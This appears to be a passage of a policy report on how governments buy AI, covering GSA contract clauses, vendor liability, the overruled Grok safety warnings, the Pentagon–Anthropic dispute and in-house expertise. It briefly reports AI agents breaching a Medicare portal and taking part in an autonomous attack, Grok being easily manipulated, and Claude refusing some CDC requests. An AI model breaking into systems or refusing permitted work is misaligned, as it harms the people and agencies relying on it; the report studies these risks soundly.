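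If the agency ends an order for cause, the vendor pays at most 25% of the value of the affected order toward the cost of removing the system. Suppose the benefits agency has a $400,000 order, and moving its records, retraining staff and reopening telephone lines costs $250,000. Vendor A would pay at most $100,000, and the agency would pay at least $150,000. An officer who knows this may put up with a poor assistant for longer. To use the term, she needs an estimate of the removal costs before she signs, and evidence of the fault that justifies ending the order.

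The March draft had no cap, so a small vendor could have faced a bill several times its fee. Some limit was reasonable, but GSA tied it to the value of the order, and GSA has made deals at token prices. A vendor would owe at most 25 cents on a one-dollar order. A fixed minimum would make the term useful for those deals too.

The clause also contains more routine duties, which Zava and Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) describes. An official can enforce most of them with good records.

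| What the vendor must do | What the officer needs |
|---|---|
| Report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours | An inbox that somebody reads |
| Use reasonable efforts to offer a new model alongside the old one before replacing it, for 30 days (major versions) or 15 days (minor ones) | The replacement date, and test questions ready to run |
| Where another company controls the model's retirement, pass on its notice within five business days | The name of the underlying model, and its developer's published retirement dates |
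| Delete government data at the end of the contract, including backups and fine-tuned models, and document the deletion | A list of everything the vendor held |
| Provide a summary of the steps that an AI agent took, where the system records them | A caseworker who can compare the summary with the claims database |

An agency that starts writing its test questions when the notice arrives will probably run out of time. Zava gives a recent example. On 30 September, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. OpenAI had scheduled its own testing tools to shut down the same day. A customer that used those tools to compare that version with its replacement would have had two months to rebuild its tests and run them.

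The agent summaries also need careful reading, because the clause describes them as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". They could show that Vendor B's assistant opened a claimant's file at 2 a.m. and changed an address, but they would not reliably show why it did so.

### Who answers for somebody else's model

Vendors A and B built their assistants on models that other companies trained. Contractors in this position made the strongest objections to GSA's drafts. In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell to the government, argued that most contractors only integrate or use a model, so they can't guarantee its neutrality, stop its developer's staff from reading messages, or make the developer disclose the steps behind an answer. The coalition wanted a safe harbour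 for contractors that broke the clause because the developer wouldn't cooperate.

Palantir went further, calling it "irrational" to hold a platform provider to the rule for models it doesn't control and urging GSA to withdraw the rule (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). Nvidia objected because GSA's draft would have passed duties on to developers who publish their models openly and may never see any government data. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, also called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable.

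There is a good argument for holding the contractor responsible anyway. The benefits agency has a contract with Vendor A but not with the developer. Vendor A chose the model, can switch to another, and can include the risk in its price. If it could avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier, nobody would owe the agency anything when the model went wrong. The argument against is that Vendor A may have bought the model on terms it couldn't negotiate, so making it promise things it can't deliver would only raise its price or drive it out of the market. Some companies warned GSA that they might sell to the government by other routes.

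GSA's compromise keeps the contractor responsible for carrying out the clause, but the contractor need only make best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors, and it passes duties on only to those that handle government data. This follows Nvidia's suggestion that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". GSA also excused fully open models, whose developers publish their training data and code as well as the model, from the foreign-control requirements that contractors must pass on. It did not excuse models whose developers publish only the weights.

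Nvidia's principle works well for leaks. If Vendor A downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, the developer never receives claimants' messages, so it can't leak them. The principle works less well for bad answers, because a model that invents deadlines will do so wherever the data is. Vendor A would then be the only company the agency could pursue, under a clause that requires reasonable efforts on accuracy. Before she signs, she should therefore ask Vendor A what its own supplier has promised it and how quickly it could move the assistant to another model.

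### Where contract terms stop working

Contract terms protect only buyers whose contracts include them. The law firm PilieroMazza noted that the June draft applied only to GSA contracts, which would leave out the Pentagon's large AI awards. Cities often have too little leverage to change a vendor's standard terms. GSA's clause overrides a vendor's click-through terms only if a contracting officer has put the clause in a contract, which doesn't happen when an employee signs up for a free tool.

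Older contracts pose a related difficulty, as FEMA found with its planning tool. GSA lets contracting officers decide whether to add the new clause to existing contracts. The vendor would presumably have to agree, and since it already has the agency's business, it might want something in return. Officials can add a term most easily before the vendor knows it has won.

Even a well-drafted promise does little to change a vendor's behavior if nobody can tell when the vendor breaks it. With the payment of $20,000 for each leaked record, a vendor that expects ten leaks a year would expect to pay $200,000 if the agency discovered them all, but only $20,000 if it discovered one in ten. The vendor would then have much less reason to spend money on safeguards. The agency could multiply the payment by ten to compensate, but a careful vendor caught with one unlucky leak would then owe $200,000, and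 small companies might not bid. Finding more of the leaks would be better. The agency could add fictional claimants to its database and pay testers to try to extract their details, which would reveal weaknesses without exposing real people.

There is no simple, reliable way to tell whether the vendor trained a model on claimants' messages. The contracting officer can get a written promise not to train on them and, when the contract ends, a record that they were deleted. Both come from the vendor, so they don't prove much. But the promise gives an employee who knows it is false something definite to report, and it gives the agency something to enforce if the truth comes out.

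Notice terms are also limited because a vendor owes contractual notice only to its own customers. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in Australia in June 2026 and that the government did not learn of it until September. GSA's March draft would have required contractors to report any confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours and give daily updates until they resolved it. A buyer with that term would have heard within days of the vendor's discovery. But such a term covers incidents involving the system the government bought. If an agent working for somebody else gets into a government portal, the portal's owner has no contract to enforce, and only general law can oblige the AI company to report it.

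The benefits agency has its own portal, where claimants upload payslips and medical letters. Vendor A could fulfil its contract completely while an AI agent run by a stranger got into the portal. The agency would have to rely on its own access controls and logs to stop or detect that agent, and its security staff can maintain those without any AI company's cooperation.

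## Do warnings change purchasing decisions?

Tests and contract terms protect claimants only if somebody acts on what they reveal. If the benefits agency's testers extract ten claimants' records from Vendor B's assistant and report it, but the agency head buys the assistant anyway, more training for the contracting officer would have made no difference. Something similar seems to have happened in the US government, where specialists warned about one frontier model and their superiors bought it. The Pentagon, which has many specialists, removed a different model in a dispute that had little to do with test results.

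### The warnings about Grok

Most of the detail about xAI's Grok model comes from The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026), which relied heavily on unnamed people familiar with the matter.

The earliest warnings influenced purchasing decisions. During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue any use of Grok. Its staff thought the safeguards were weak, found it hard to trace the training data, and believed xAI hadn't done enough adversarial testing of its own model. In November 2024, a secret NSA review of several models found security problems in Grok that it did not find in others, including Anthropic's Claude. The findings made some parts of the Pentagon reluctant to use Grok. These were refusals made at least partly on safety grounds, and GAO's 13 cases included none.

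In July 2025, the same Pentagon office, under a new administration, gave xAI one of its four frontier AI awards. GSA also seemed about to approve Grok that summer when the chatbot began producing Nazi propaganda and antisemitic messages. According to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, the White House then told GSA to put Grok back on its purchasing list. Josh Gruenbaum, a senior GSA official, emailed staff to have the reseller arrange it "immediately".

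In September 2025, GSA cleared Grok for every agency. *GSA Clears xAI’s Grok 4 for Federal Use*, Particle.news' summary of other outlets' reports, gives the price as $0.42 per agency for 18 months and states that GSA's AI safety team had reviewed the model and found it suitable. If the team reviewed the model after the White House's order, its members would have known which answer their leaders wanted.

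By February 2026 a GSA team had sent top officials a report concluding that Grok's failures showed "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations" and were not confined to unusual cases. According to *Federal Officials Are Right to Warn About Grok Safety*, a statement by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, the officials complained that the model was too compliant and too easy to manipulate. At the Pentagon, responsible AI chief Matthew Johnson's team had sent its own memos up the chain of command. Johnson resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

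The Pentagon still agreed to let Grok into classified systems, and its spokesman said the department was "excited" to have xAI on board. Gruenbaum said GSA had followed established procedures and would keep Grok on schedule. xAI didn't respond to the Journal, but Particle.news' *Pentagon Clears Musk’s Grok for Classified Use Despite Safety Warnings* reports that the head of GSA took his concerns to the White House, whose chief of staff called the company. xAI told her it had a separate platform for government and was working on safety fixes.

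That reply may be a good one, because GSA's team had found the failures in "unguarded configurations", and SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed how differently a model can behave once its developer adds the full safeguards. GSA's team could have checked by repeating its tests on the government platform, but the public accounts don't mention a retest. Two weeks after the Journal's report, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) wrote to Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, asking whether the Pentagon had put Grok through its usual testing and whether it had required xAI to fix what GSA and the NSA had found. She asked for answers by 30 March. By September, military staff were using Grok and liked its speed, according to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

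The warnings had the most effect where specialists controlled access. GSA staff added xAI's logo to the USAi platform as instructed, but the model itself stayed off, largely because of the safety concerns. In February the platform displayed xAI's logo but offered models only from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

### A new model in an approved service

GPT-5.6 reached agencies with much less argument. On 4 August, Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that agencies could use the models through ChatGPT Enterprise, weeks after one of the models had played a part in an autonomous digital attack.

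The government had authorised ChatGPT Enterprise under FedRAMP, the scheme in which private assessors check cloud services. The authorisation covers, for example, who can log in, how the company encrypts data and what it does after a break-in. The assessors don't give the model a goal and tools to see whether it will attack other people's computers. An official who read "FedRAMP-authorised" could correctly conclude that OpenAI protected agency data and still know nothing about how GPT-5.6 behaves when it works alone.

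Despite the attack, a cautious agency could have allowed the chat window in August and held back the agents until OpenAI had explained what went wrong and what it had changed. A model that can only draft letters in a chat window cannot break into anything, but one with access to the agency's email and claims database might be able to.

But it isn't clear that any buyer had to make that choice. Somebody has to sign a new contract on its award date, but a new model can appear in an existing subscription's menu without a new signature. GSA's clause, which provides a period for running the old and new models side by side, took effect only in October. An evaluator at the benefits agency who read about the attack in July would have had evidence, and possibly the expertise to interpret it, but no pending decision to use it in.

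### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the third case the government had the experts, the evidence and a formal decision. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's models since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on use and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

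The table draws on Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case database entry, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders that every Pentagon AI contract permit "any lawful use" |
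| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth tells military contractors to stop doing business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws |
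| March | Lin temporarily blocks the measures in the California case |
| 8 April | The appeals court in Washington declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full Washington court to rehear the case |

Trump's announcement came more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline expired.

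Lin struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. Civilian agencies can therefore buy Claude again, and GSA has since expanded its deal with Anthropic. The Washington court upheld the designation under the second law, which keeps Anthropic out of military contracts. As of 20 November, the full court had not said whether it would rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

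Part of the Pentagon's case is that a model might refuse or stop at a critical moment if its supplier restricts what it may do. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, found this a "deeply sobering prospect", according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government could point to one example from 2025, when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners worked out a solution.

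The other part of the case is about who decides. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, argued that a company can't become embedded in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael said Anthropic had suggested that the military could call the company in real time to ask for exceptions.

Anthropic replied that it was describing the limits of its own product. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet be trusted to run lethal weapons without a human, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible in surveillance. The restrictions were only contract terms. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, Anthropic can't see the military's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another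 supplier. In its petition for a rehearing, the company warned that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

Lin accepted most of this. By the time she ruled, the government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left only its claim that it could not trust the company. She thought the government's conduct undermined that claim. Hegseth had threatened to use a law for compelling essential suppliers, and the day after the formal designation Michael had emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in the Washington case, writing that a contractor's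 "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was not the kind of risk the law meant.

A buyer may reasonably refuse a product with conditions it can't accept, and Lin herself wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its supplier. The courts disagreed about the Pentagon's decision to also label the company a danger. Neither side based its argument on a test of how safely Claude behaved. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each Claude model before using it, and Lin found nothing in the government's file explaining why those tests would miss a hidden fault. In court, government lawyers argued that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would hardware (NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)).

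If that argument is right, it applies equally to Grok. In the last week of February 2026, the Pentagon was admitting Grok to its classified systems, though the NSA had singled it out for security problems, and expelling Anthropic's model, which the NSA had not singled out. Of the two companies, only xAI had accepted the "all lawful" wording. Other AI companies could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon cared more about their terms than their safety records.

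Civilian agencies followed the president's order within days, without having to find a fault in Claude first. GSA removed Claude from USAi, the Treasury stopped using it, and VA suspended access. If Vendor A's assistant had run on Claude, the benefits agency would probably have had to switch it off in March, whatever its own tests showed.

### Why officials go ahead

These cases are not a fair sample, because reporters and courts hear about warnings that leaders overrule but rarely about warnings that end a purchase. There is some evidence that the problem is wider, since some of the city reviewers Johnson and colleagues described could advise against a purchase but not refuse it. Five of the seven cities also couldn't build their own AI, so a manager who followed a reviewer's advice not to buy might have had to go without.

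A near-free price makes a warning easier to overrule. The Army and VA turned systems down largely because of cost, but Grok costs each agency $0.42, so refusing it saves almost nothing. Edwards (2025), in *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, argued that the one-dollar deals would make the government dependent on a few companies, and that the price leaves out the work of staff who have to correct the AI's mistakes on top of their usual jobs.

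Deadlines and political priorities also make officials less likely to act on warnings. A reviewer who needs a month to test a model looks like an obstacle when the agency's leaders have promised to stay on schedule. Leaders' enthusiasm can also make caution look like a failure to keep up. One official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that he wouldn't let staff bring work into his office unless they had put it through AI at least once. Few of his staff would volunteer to write a memo opposing a new model.

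The same warning is less likely to change an officer's decision once a supplier is in place. Suppose a tester finds that Vendor A's assistant has a one-in-five chance each year of a leak that would cost $500,000, or $100,000 a year on average. Before signing, the officer can avoid this risk by choosing Vendor B, if B's assistant is equally good and costs the same. After a year of use, removing Vendor A's assistant would cost the agency $250,000, while expected leak losses over the two years left on the contract would be $200,000. She would therefore keep Vendor A, even though the risk to claimants is the same.

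The Pentagon's experience shows that an agency can replace even a deeply embedded supplier when its leaders want to badly enough. Michael told Vincent that about 90% of classified work had moved off Claude by 10 September, little more than six months after the order. He also said that relying on a single model, whoever made it, had been a mistake. A benefits office has fewer engineers and less money, but it could still keep a second vendor's assistant tested and ready.

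### When a leader may overrule the experts

There is a reasonable case for leaders sometimes rejecting their experts' advice. A safety team can measure how often Grok complies with a harmful request, but it isn't responsible for deciding how useful the model is to the military. For example, officials found Grok good at imitating an adversary, which is useful in war games and might depend on the looseness that worried the testers. Reviewers may also lean towards caution because they are blamed when something they approved goes wrong, but seldom when a delay leaves claimants waiting on the phone. Voters can also remove a president, who can remove an agency head, but they don't elect the testers.

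I find this persuasive as far as it goes, but it supports only a leader who has actually considered the warning.

The people who would bear the harm, such as claimants whose records leak, usually have no say in the decision. Voters can't hold a leader responsible for a risk they never hear about, and the public learned of the Grok warnings only because somebody talked to reporters. The leader's reason must also be lawful. Lin concluded that the government had acted to make a public example of a critic, which deference to national security would not excuse.

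A written record helps show whether officials weighed a risk or ignored a warning. The law that Lin applied already requires one when the Pentagon excludes a supplier. The defence secretary must consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. Hegseth's file didn't meet these requirements in the California case. The only rationale in it was a four-page memo by Michael, written after two of the three measures that Anthropic challenged, and nothing in the file described a milder option. Lin could still use the file to check the government's stated reasons against its conduct.

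Leaders who accept a risky supplier should document their decision at least as well as those who exclude one. Warren's letter is a reasonable guide to what the record should include, since she asked for a summary of each concern and what the Pentagon had done about it. OMB already requires a signed acceptance of risk for high-impact uses.

At the benefits agency, the record could fit on one page. Suppose the agency head wants Vendor B's assistant despite the ten leaked records. Before the contracting officer signs, he would write down:

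- what the testers found, in their own words, with the version they tested and the number of attempts;
- why he is going ahead, for example because callers wait so long that some miss their appeal deadlines;
- which alternatives he rejected, such as a three-month delay or an assistant that can't open claimants' files;
- what Vendor B must fix, by when, and who will repeat the test;
- what result would make him switch the assistant off.

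The testers should get a copy of the official's one-page explanation and be able to attach their disagreement. If some of the findings are secret, the agency can withhold them and still publish his reasons. Writing the page would take him perhaps an hour, and he couldn't do it without reading the warning. Over several years, the agency could also use these pages to learn whose judgement to trust. If he overruled the testers on ten purchases and none of the harms they predicted occurred, they may be too cautious. If the predicted harms occurred in four of the ten, his successor should listen to the testers more.

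## What expertise and powers would a government need?

When the agency head overrules his testers, his one-page explanation is useful only if someone at the agency could find and describe the fault. The benefits agency buys the assistant from outside and may hire outside testers too, which raises the question of how much expertise it must keep in-house. Britain's nuclear industry has a fairly precise answer.

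### The informed customer

A nuclear operator contracts out a lot of work, including some that affects safety, but remains responsible for the result. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) therefore expects it to be an "intelligent customer". ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), a guide for its inspectors, says such a customer can tell when it needs outside work, specify and supervise that work, set standards for it, and judge whether to accept it. The guide also gives the International Atomic Energy Agency's shorter definition, which is the competence to specify a product and then assess whether it meets the specification.

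This takes less technical depth than it may seem. A plant operator might hire a contractor to write a safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe. The operator's staff need not be able to do the detailed analysis themselves, but they must be able to check the contractor's qualifications, method and data, understand the limits of the analysis, and challenge it. By that standard, nobody at the benefits agency needs to know how to train a model, but somebody needs to ask Vendor A whether its 1,000 test questions resemble claimants' questions, and to recognise a poor answer.

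Several of ONR's expectations would carry over to AI. The company that designed a reactor may work with the operator for years, but ONR doesn't count its knowledge as the operator's own. Similarly, if Vendor A sends engineers to help the agency's staff use the assistant, the agency gains help but no independent judgement. ONR also expects operators to plan for the absence of anyone who is the only person in a role. It treats the board as the ultimate intelligent customer and wants its members trained for that. Operators may match their effort to the hazard, so they can put less effort into checking minor work.

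ONR has reasons to insist on this. It writes that decisions about contractors contributed directly to accidents and near misses in several dangerous industries, including the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005 and the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

British defence policy is closer to AI purchasing, because it deals with technology that companies develop mainly for other customers. In its 2012 white paper *National Security Through Technology*, the UK government said it could not keep deep expertise in every field, so it planned to rely partly on trusted outside sources and on retained experts with broad knowledge. But because the government generally remains responsible for safety, it said it would need enough in-house expertise to understand the risks properly. It also warned that some specialist skills take a decade to develop and that discontinued capabilities are often extremely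 hard to rebuild.

The nuclear comparison does not hold for enforcement. British nuclear operators must keep adequate staff as a condition of their licence and must control any reorganisation that could affect safety. An operator that wants to contract out much of its technical work must assess the effects and share the assessment with the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). By contrast, no regulator can stop an agency that has lost its AI experts from buying AI.

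### What governments have now

The Pentagon authorised ten posts for responsible AI, its programme for making AI systems safe and trustworthy. It had filled three by February 2026, according to Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The programme's chief resigned that month. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the October 2026 audit that is the source of that figure, recommends that the Pentagon address these workforce needs. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies while the office restructured, according to *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of the audit by the news site Bot Mutiny.

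The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI by that month. Three people reviewing them full time for a year, at about 1,800 hours each, would have about 14 hours for each use. The military services and defence agencies also have reviewers, since the Pentagon leaves most of the implementation to them, but it is hard to say how many experts they have. GAO's earlier recommendation that the Pentagon fully define and identify its AI workforce is still open.

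A different Pentagon office independently checks whether new weapons work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30 (Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026)). He called the functions he wanted to remove redundant and non-essential. The office had grown back to 45 posts by January 2026, according to figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of weapons programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because the Pentagon had finished testing some and cancelled others.

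The remaining staff told GAO that they had to take on more programmes, some in fields they didn't know, and that they expected more weapons with undocumented shortcomings to reach troops. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) notes that GAO reported this risk but no confirmed cases. The office doesn't specialise in AI, but any government that plans to rely on a central testing body should consider that one memo removed three-quarters of this office's posts.

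The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) is more like the benefits agency, since it deals with the public and buys much of its AI. Another audit with the same main title, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found in March that the number of AI uses at the IRS had grown from 10 in August 2022 to 126 in June 2025. About 80% of them involved contractors. Over roughly the last six months of that period, the team that oversees AI lost more than three-quarters of its staff, and in May and June the procurement office lost more than 40%. When the Treasury demanded that the IRS justify individual contracts, officials struggled to answer some of the questions because the procurement staff who knew the technical details had left.

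The IRS could not easily replace them. It was under a hiring freeze, and a government-wide rule allowed only one new employee for every four who left. It also had not worked out which AI skills it needed.

GAO wants more experts and promises in its 2027–2032 plan to streamline hiring in AI and data science, although its IT unit has lost many staff (Will (2026), in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years*). Those hires would help Congress find out what went wrong with a purchase, but they wouldn't advise the contracting officer choosing between Vendors A and B.

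Some other governments have put more into central support. Open Contracting Partnership's *Governments risk "expensive failures" without smarter AI procurement, new report warns* describes how Australia's Digital Transformation Agency wrote policies, technical standards and model contract clauses for AI, then built the guidance into the online marketplace where officials buy technology, so buyers see it even if they didn't know it existed. Chile's national digital agency set up a "sandbox", a protected environment where it tests vendors' claims before full deployment. The partnership doesn't report whether Australian or Chilean officials reject more bad products as a result. The Australian agency says buyers still often bring in their technical and procurement teams too late.

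### Five layers

A government with few experts should use them for work only they can do, and design everything else so that a contracting officer can do it without them. The design below has five layers.

| Layer | Who supplies the technical judgement | What the contracting officer does |
|---|---|---|
| Shared testing of models | A central body, once for each model version | Checks that the version in the offer is the one on the list |
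| Expert team in each agency | One or more specialists on the agency's payroll | Contacts the team before she writes the solicitation |
| Pooled questionnaires and contract terms | Experts who work for many governments at once | Attaches the form and the terms, and notes what the vendor changed |
| Refusal rules | Experts, who write the rules in advance | Rejects any offer that fails one |
| Written reason for overruling a warning | The testers, whose findings the leader must answer | Doesn't sign until the page is in the file |

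Shared testing would build on work that GSA and the US testing centre already do. Each entry on the central list should name the exact version, the date and what the testers examined, and should lapse when the developer replaces the model. A contracting officer would learn too little from a plain "approved". In a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Quay-de la Vallee, Shetty and Laird argue that the government-wide bodies that support agencies lack necessary expertise and struggle to provide enough detail, so the central testers would need more staff as well as a better list.

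Testing models centrally also leaves a lot for agencies to do. Officials who run some of the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that results depend more on the quality of the vendor's service than on that of the algorithms. The agency's own team would therefore spend most of its time on the assistant, checking, for example, how it searches the rulebook, what it does with a forged payslip, and how quickly the vendor corrects mistakes.

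That team needs powers as well as knowledge. It must see every AI purchase, including free tools and renewals, so the purchasing system has to alert it automatically. It must be able to demand the vendor's test results, run its own tests, and hold up a purchase until it has reported. The agency head should make the final decision, because he or she is accountable for judgements about claimants' interests, such as whether shorter queues justify a small risk of leaks.

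The team's place in the hierarchy affects whether anyone listens to it. According to Military Times, the deputy directors of the Pentagon's weapons-testing office used to have roughly the standing of a two-star general in dealings with the armed services. Hegseth's reorganisation abolished those posts and gave the work to lower-ranking staff. The Pentagon's AI office reported to the deputy defence secretary until August 2025, when it moved under the official in charge of research and engineering. At the benefits agency, the experts should report to someone other than the manager who wants the assistant.

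The GovAI Coalition, which wrote the AI FactSheet, shows how governments can pool the third layer. A vendor fills in one form, and any of the coalition's 600 members can read it, but each member still has to judge the answers. If 50 governments were considering the same tool for checking building permits and each spent eight hours assessing the form, that would take 400 hours, and many of the readers wouldn't know what a good answer looks like. Two experts working for the coalition could instead mark the form independently, taking 16 hours in total, and publish their marks with reasons. Members would have to pay for the experts, and vendors would probably contest low marks, but every member would get a better assessment than it could produce alone.

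Shared contract terms would also help, because most governments haven't written good ones. The Federation of American Scientists analysed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah. It found that 77% of their provisions were standard boilerplate, while 5.3% dealt with transparency and 2.4% with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts run for a decade or more, so a state that doesn't require test results at the start may have to wait years to add that requirement.

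The fourth layer turns expert advice into rules that require no expertise to apply, as one city did when it refused vendors who called basic performance data "proprietary". For a product that handles personal records or advises the public, the agency could reject an offer if:

- the vendor doesn't name the underlying model and its version;
- the vendor reports no test results, or reports them without the number of tests;
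- the vendor won't provide a working copy before the agency signs;
- the vendor won't give notice before it replaces the model;
- the agency has no way to keep the service running with the product switched off.

The last rule tests the agency as much as the vendor. All five rules have yes-or-no answers, so a vendor can easily meet them with poor evidence, and the expert team has to judge whatever passes. Rigid rules will also sometimes exclude the best product, for example when a large developer refuses to promise notice to anybody. The agency head could then waive the rule and record the reason.

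Federal officials already write justifications of this kind, though sometimes for the opposite purpose. Since 2025, the Treasury has required staff who want to buy a noncommercial product to justify it in writing. An IRS official must therefore explain why the agency needs a custom system, even though it could have stronger safeguards than a commercial one. Leaders could use the same form to explain why they are buying a commercial system against the advice of the agency's testers.

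### Staffing one agency

Suppose the benefits agency makes 60 AI purchases a year. The hours below are assumptions, since nobody seems to have published measurements, and they cover only the expert team's work.

| Size of purchase | Example | Number a year | Expert hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Transcription tool for staff meetings | 45 | 4 | 180 |
| Medium | Assistant that drafts caseworkers' letters | 12 | 40 | 480 |
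| Large | Assistant that answers claimants | 3 | 400 | 1,200 |
| All | | 60 | | 1,860 |

In four hours, an expert can read the questionnaire, check the model against the central list and confirm that the tool won't handle claimants' records. In 40 hours, she can also test the product with a few hundred questions and speak to earlier customers. In 400 hours, she can help with the solicitation, attack a copy of the assistant that uses a dummy database, and plan how to test updates. A full-time employee works around 1,800 hours a year after leave and public holidays, so the agency needs about one expert.

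The agency should sort purchases by what the product can access and do, because even a free tool can put claimants' records at risk. The federation recommends such reviews, with more scrutiny for riskier purchases, and cites San José and Colorado as models.

The total depends heavily on the first layer. Suppose nobody shares tests of models, the 15 medium and large purchases run on ten different model versions, and a basic check of each version takes 500 hours. The checks would add 5,000 hours, bringing the total to 6,860, or nearly four experts. If the developers replaced each model once during the year, repeating the checks would raise the total to 11,860 hours, or between six and seven experts.

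Duplication across government would be far more wasteful. Fifty such agencies would need almost 140 experts to check models for 250,000 hours a year, even without any replacements. A central body that tested 20 new models a year for 500 hours each would need fewer than six. Even if it spent ten times as long on each model, which would probably produce much better results, it would need about 56.

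One expert per agency is still too few. The 1,860 hours exclude checks after the contract begins. If each of the 15 medium and large products changed four times a year and each check took ten hours, the total would rise by 600 hours to 2,460. The estimate depends most on the large purchases, which take up nearly two-thirds of the time. If each took 800 hours, the total would rise by 1,200 hours, whereas doubling the time spent on small purchases would add only 180. ONR's worry about roles that depend on a single person also applies here, because an expert who falls ill in September could leave three large purchases without a reviewer.

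Two experts would be a sensible minimum for this agency. At $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $500,000 a year. The federation put the median value of more than 600 state AI contracts at about $1 million. If the 15 medium and large purchases cost that much each, the team would add about 3% to the bill and would pay for itself by preventing one failed purchase every two years. That seems achievable, given how much better competent offices do in ordinary purchasing.

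A small city might buy five AI products a year and need an expert for only 155 hours, about a month's work. That is too little for a full-time job, but the city may need the help more than a federal agency does. ONR expects smaller nuclear operators to be strong informed customers because they rely more on suppliers. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* finds that federal use of AI is concentrated in a handful of large agencies, so small agencies probably have the least practice too. Twelve cities could share one expert, ideally through a body such as the GovAI Coalition that would keep the position going if a member dropped out.

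### Delay, small vendors and lost experts

Many officials think that buying AI already takes too long. An adviser at the Transportation Department says in *GSA, NASA, DOT Officials Share New AI Procurement Strategies* (Bennet, 2026) that models' capabilities double roughly every seven months. Another review could mean that an agency buys a model just as a better one replaces it, while claimants wait longer on the phone.

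The 400-hour review in the staffing example would cause less delay than the existing paperwork. It would take one expert ten weeks, or two experts five, and some of it can run alongside the rest of the purchase. Leaders at VA told GAO that contract approval alone can take up to a year, so an agency in a hurry would save more time by shortening approvals than by skipping tests. Rapid progress also makes testing more useful, because experience with last year's model is a poor guide to this year's.

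Queues are a bigger problem. If two large purchases arrive in the same month, one may wait ten weeks before anyone looks at it. The agency could hire an outside tester for busy periods. It could also let small purchases go ahead if the team hasn't replied within, say, three working days. Managers would then have no reason to resent the team for delaying something like a transcription tool, but a team that was always late would in effect be approving every small purchase.

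Extra demands could also drive out small vendors. GAO notes that companies new to government already worry about intellectual property, slow awards and special accounting systems. Suppose answering an agency's questions costs a vendor $10,000 in staff time. That is 1% of a $1 million contract but 25% of a $40,000 one, and a small company may also have to spend it on every bid it loses. If buyers lose their small vendors, they depend more on a few large ones, which weakens their power to refuse.

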